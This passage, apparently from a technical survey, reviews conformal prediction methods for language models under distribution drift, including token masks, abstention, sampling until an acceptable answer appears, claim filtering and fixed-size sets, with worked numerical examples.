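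Kotla and Kotla also chose the temperature on the calibration data, although the exact guarantee requires a score fixed before calibration. A temperature of 0.2 gave 90.2% coverage with sets of 8.7 tokens, while 0.05 gave 72.3% coverage with sets of 1.8. The sets are much smaller than the original ones at all these settings, but the figure of 4.3 tokens needs replication.

### When the mask removes the correct token

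Kotla and Kotla prove that if a share p of correct tokens survives their method's mask, coverage is at least (1 − α)p. With p = 0.95 and α = 0.1, that is 85.5%, which is lower than the 90% guarantee they claim the method preserves.

They take p to be 1 because the mask kept the correct token for all 1,000 validation prompts, but they had used the same prompts to decide which tokens to remove, so this check is too favourable. Even an independent check of 1,000 prompts with no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%. The mask also removes the end-of-text token, which is the correct next token wherever a text ends. This would matter for a system that writes whole passages, though it does not affect the first token of an answer.

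Without drift, the guarantee is easy to repair by giving every removed token the highest possible score. A correct token that the mask removed then counts as a miss during calibration, which raises the threshold. Coverage over the whole vocabulary is then at least 90%, as long as the threshold stays below that highest score. The published algorithm appears to do this already, because a removed token has zero probability and therefore a cumulative score of one.

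After drift, no threshold can restore a token that the mask has removed. Suppose an operator builds the mask from English prose and users then start asking for code. If the mask excludes 15% of the correct tokens in code, coverage on code cannot exceed 85%. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) would not solve this because it only adjusts the threshold, which is also why it fails with a cap on set size.

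In the preprint's one test under drift, Kotla and Kotla kept the mask and temperature from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and applied the method to WikiText-103. Coverage was 88.4%, the sets averaged 6.7 tokens, and no correct token fell outside the mask. The shift was mild because both datasets contain English text from Wikipedia. Kotla and Kotla acknowledge that code or other languages would need their own masks, but did not test either.

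Recalibrating on WikiText raised coverage to 90.1% and reduced the average set to 5.9 tokens. A new threshold alone cannot do both on the same test cases, because raising coverage requires a higher threshold, which never makes a set smaller. The test cases or another setting must also have changed.

### Letting the model decline

Zhou and Cheng (Findings of ACL 2026) address drift and large sets together. They trained three open models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B) on one subject area after another and tested them on open-ended questions. For each question, the model writes several answers. The method groups similar answers, so a prediction set is a list of distinct answers. It scores each group partly by its frequency.

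The first part of the method estimates how many new questions come from each domain. It assigns each question to the domain whose average embedding is closest, then uses the known errors on calibration questions to correct the counts. Suppose this assignment puts 90% of science questions and 20% of history questions in the science group. If 480 of 1,000 new questions land there, the number of science questions S satisfies

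0.9S + 0.2(1,000 − S) = 480

This gives S = 400. With a matrix of error rates, the same calculation works for more domains. Zhou and Cheng divided TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, into five domains, and the estimates were off by at most 11% of a domain's true count. On HotpotQA, where the domains overlapped more, the largest error was 24%.

The method then reweights or resamples the calibration cases to match the estimated mix, assuming that questions within a domain are exchangeable. Like other reweighting methods, it cannot correct for a domain missing from the calibration data, and the operator has to generate new calibration answers after every round of training.

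The second part decides when to decline. It calculates the entropy of the answer groups and divides it by its largest possible value:

normalised entropy = −(1/log M) × Σⱼ fⱼ log fⱼ

Here M is the number of answers the model wrote and fⱼ is the share in group j. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the normalised entropy is 0.35. It is 0 when all ten agree and 1 when all ten differ.

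The model declines to answer at high entropy, adds "can't answer" to the prediction set at intermediate entropy, and returns an ordinary set at low entropy. As written, the paper's inequalities would make the model decline at low entropy, which contradicts the accompanying explanation, so the signs are probably reversed.

### What the smaller sets leave out

Without correction for the domain mix, coverage on TriviaQA was too high when most questions came from geography, an easy domain, and too low when most came from entertainment, a hard one. Reweighting and resampling both brought coverage close to the target. Each cell in the table gives the average set size with reweighting and refusal, first for a 90% target and then for a 95% target.

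| Model | Balanced mix | Mostly entertainment | Mostly geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.38, 7.95 | 3.72, 10.49 | 2.54, 4.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.35, 3.67 | 2.78, 6.95 | 2.02, 2.73 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.36, 13.25 | 11.11, 16.44 | 2.72, 8.82 |

The sets were smaller than those of two earlier methods, especially at high coverage targets, but the gains were small on MMLU, where each question has only four options. The sets still grew when hard questions dominated. At the 90% target, Gemma-7B's sets were about four times as large with mostly entertainment questions as with mostly geography questions.

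These averages do not show how often the models declined to answer, and Zhou and Cheng do not report that rate. In their analysis of set size, they count a refusal as a set of size zero. An average of 3.38 could therefore come from a model that answered every question with about 3.4 candidates, or from a less helpful one that declined a quarter of the questions and gave about 4.5 candidates for the rest.

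Coverage also has a different meaning here. Zhou and Cheng call a question answerable if at least one of the model's sampled answers is correct. For an unanswerable question, "can't answer" counts as the correct output. If r is the share of answerable questions, the overall error rate is

α = (1 − r)α₀ + r[α₁ + (1 − α₁)α]

The rate α₀ is how often the method fails to output "can't answer" when it should, and α₁ is how often it declines an answerable question. The last term covers answerable questions that it does not decline but whose set misses the correct answer. The method tries different pairs of α₀ and α₁ that satisfy this equation and picks the pair that gives the smallest sets on average.

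Suppose it recognises every unanswerable question, so that α₀ is zero, and the target is 90%. The equation then gives these results:

| Share of answerable questions | Answerable questions declined | Coverage of answerable questions | Share of all questions whose set contains a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 88.9% | 80% |
| 70% | 4.8% | 85.7% | 60% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 80.0% | 40% |
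| 20% | 44.4% | 50.0% | 10% |

Overall coverage is 90% in every row, but in the last row the user gets a correct answer to only one question in ten, and the system declines nearly half of the questions it could have answered. If drift makes more questions unanswerable, a recalibrated system can keep the same overall coverage while giving fewer correct answers. Operators therefore need to report the refusal rate and the coverage of answerable questions along with overall coverage.

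### Sampling answers until one is good enough

Conformal language modeling, the sampling method of Quach and colleagues, keeps free-text sets small by stopping early on easy prompts and drawing more answers on hard ones.

A simplified example from their paper shows how many draws this can take. If every draw independently has a probability p of being acceptable, reaching an error rate of ε requires log(ε)/log(1 − p) draws, rounded up. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives:

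| Chance that one draw is acceptable | Draws needed for 90% | Chance of an acceptable answer within 20 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 22 | 87.8% |
| 5% | 45 | 64.2% |
| 0% | No number is enough | 0% |

In practice p is unknown and differs between prompts, so the method uses calibration data to choose the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence. For each combination of thresholds, it counts the calibration prompts that ended without an acceptable answer and tests whether the true error rate could exceed ε. With 1,000 prompts, ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion, a single combination passes with at most about 84 failures. The method then chooses a passing combination that keeps both the sets and the number of unnecessary draws small.

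Quach and colleagues drew at most 20 answers per prompt in their experiments. If the model never produces a correct answer, the method stops at that limit, or earlier if the confidence score is misleadingly high. It then returns only wrong answers. This failure counts towards the permitted error rate, and the user may get no warning.

If the model often fails to produce an acceptable answer within the sampling limit, the method cannot reach its target error rate. Suppose the model produces an acceptable answer within 20 draws for only 85% of prompts. No thresholds can bring the error rate below 15%, so with ε = 0.1 the method should normally find no valid combination of thresholds and return no procedure. It cannot fall back on returning the full vocabulary, as a token-level method can.

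The experiments covered radiology reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with LLaMA-13B generating the trivia answers. Averaged over 100 trials, error rates never exceeded the target. On trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's own probabilities produced sets that were, on average across the range of error rates, less than half the size of those produced by taking a fixed number of answers. These models were small by current standards, and a better model would need fewer samples on the same questions.

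If the share of prompts that the model cannot answer rises from 5% to 25% because of drift, coverage cannot exceed 75% until the model improves. Even when the model can produce the correct answer, a stopping rule based on the model's confidence may stop too early on unfamiliar prompts.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A set of complete answers does not tell the user which statements in them are true. Quach and colleagues added a second procedure that picks out individual sentences and guarantees, at a chosen rate, that all the selected sentences are correct. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto developed a related approach in 2024, which removes doubtful claims from a single answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe the procedure as follows:

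1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims, and label each one as correct or incorrect.
2. Give every claim a score for how likely it is to be true. Here a higher score is better, unlike a nonconformity score.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which all the claims scoring above it are correct.
4. Sort these thresholds and take the one of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.
5. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above this threshold, and merge them into a text.

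For example, an answer might contain these five claims:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Yes |
| B | 0.90 | Yes |
| C | 0.80 | No |
| D | 0.75 | Yes |
| E | 0.60 | Yes |

The lowest safe threshold is 0.80, which removes the false claim C but also the true claims D and E. If calibration also gave a threshold of 0.80 for new answers, a similar answer would lose half of its correct claims.

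With α = 0.1, all the remaining claims are correct in at least 90% of answers, if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration ones. An answer with no claims left counts as correct because it contains no errors, just as the full set in ordinary conformal prediction counts as correct because it always contains the right answer. If there are too few calibration answers for a finite threshold, the method deletes every claim.

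As with full sets, counting empty answers as correct can hide errors in the others, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and the factuality of those answers separately. They also measure whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question. Filtering cannot improve this measure, because deleting claims cannot add a missing fact.

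They tested claim removal on biographies, mathematics problems and questions from search-engine users. The open models they evaluated ranged from 135 million to 117 billion parameters and included the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. To separate filtering from retrieval errors, they assumed that the model always received enough reference material to answer the question. Even so, the filtered answers were often of little use at high factuality levels because many were empty or nearly empty.

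The same study found that the guarantee did not hold when the data shifted or when the tests included distractors (misleading material). Chen and colleagues conclude that calibration data must closely match the conditions of use. A stricter threshold could restore factuality after drift, but only by deleting more claims. *CoFact*, which updates density ratios online, is one attempt to adjust the threshold as prompts change.

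Scoring the claims better can reduce the loss of true claims without weakening the guarantee, because fewer true claims then score below false ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, small models trained to judge whether a reference text supports a claim did at least as well as language models asked for a confidence score, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### A guarantee that varies with the answer

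In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed another method, which can issue a weaker guarantee for a difficult answer and keep more of its claims, instead of deleting most of them to reach a fixed target. They also train the function that scores the claims so that the filter removes fewer true ones.

For example, a system might guarantee 95% factuality for 80 routine answers and 70% for 20 difficult ones. The average is still 90%, and the user can see which answers need checking. But someone who needs 90% for every answer must reject the difficult ones or verify them independently.

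The stated level can also become wrong under drift. A level of 70% is based on how often similar calibration answers contained errors, so it may be too high for a new subject. Users might trust a specific number for each answer more than a single average, although both come from the same outdated data.

### Fixing the size and estimating coverage

*Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) reverses the usual procedure by having the user choose a maximum set size and then computing the corresponding miscoverage level. The limit can be fixed or vary by case, for example to allow a doctor a longer list for rare conditions.

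The method compares each candidate's nonconformity score with the average score:

E(y) = s(y) / [average of the n calibration scores and s(y)]

If the cases are exchangeable, E(y) for the correct output has an average of one. Since E(y) is also non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that the correct output's E(y) is at least 1/α with probability at most α. The set of all candidates with E(y) below 1/α therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α.

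To keep the set within a size limit, the method raises α, the stated miss rate, until few enough candidates remain. How far α rises depends on how well the best excluded candidate fits. Suppose the limit is two, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability, and the average calibration score is 0.5. If the third candidate has a probability of 0.007, its score is about 5, which is 10 times the average, so the method must set α to 0.1 to exclude it. If the third candidate has a probability of 0.08, its score is about 5 times the average, so α must rise to 0.2.

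Because α now varies from case to case, the guarantee is that average coverage is at least one minus the average α. This holds only approximately, when α stays close to its mean. The exact guarantee is that the miss rate divided by α averages at most one. If α is 0.02 for half the cases and 0.5 for the other half, the approximate guarantee is 74% coverage. But the exact guarantee would still hold if the method covered every case in the first half and none in the second, which is 50% coverage. Gauthier and colleagues give a separate guarantee that does not need the approximation.

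They estimate the average α by treating each calibration case in turn as if it were new. When the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and under some further technical conditions, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They point out that if the size limit is the same for every case, a simpler method also works: counting how often the correct output is among the top candidates. An autocomplete tool that always shows ten tokens could use this method. If the correct token appears in 940 of 1,000 calibration lists, estimated coverage is 94%, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

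Gauthier and colleagues' main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and limited prediction sets to one, two or three labels. Actual coverage was always higher than the average guarantee, partly because Markov's inequality is conservative. *Improving Backward Conformal Prediction via Non-Conformity Score Transformation* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) reduced the average gap between estimated and actual coverage from 4.20% to 1.12% by transforming the scores. This makes the reported coverage more accurate but does not improve the model's ranking.

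### Fixed-size sets under drift

Fixing the set size prevents drift from enlarging the sets, but drift can still change their coverage. If the correct token is in the top ten for 94% of the calibration prompts but only 80% of new prompts, the autocomplete tool still shows ten tokens, and the coverage estimate from the old calibration data is still 94%. The operator needs new labels to find out that the estimate is wrong.

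Changing the temperature is an exception when every candidate is a single token, because the ten most likely tokens stay the same and so does their coverage. If a probability threshold selects the set instead, a change of temperature can alter the set and its coverage, as the Doula and Mühlhäuser audit showed. The exception does not apply to quantization or further training, because either can change the ranking.

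The case-by-case α in Gauthier and colleagues' method can still be misleading after a temperature change. In the earlier example, three answers have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose calibration at a temperature of 2 gave an average score of 0.8. With a limit of two, the method returns A and B with a stated miss rate of about 48%. At a temperature of 0.5, it returns the same two answers, which are no more likely to include the correct one, but the stated miss rate falls to about 19% because the excluded answer now has a much lower probability.
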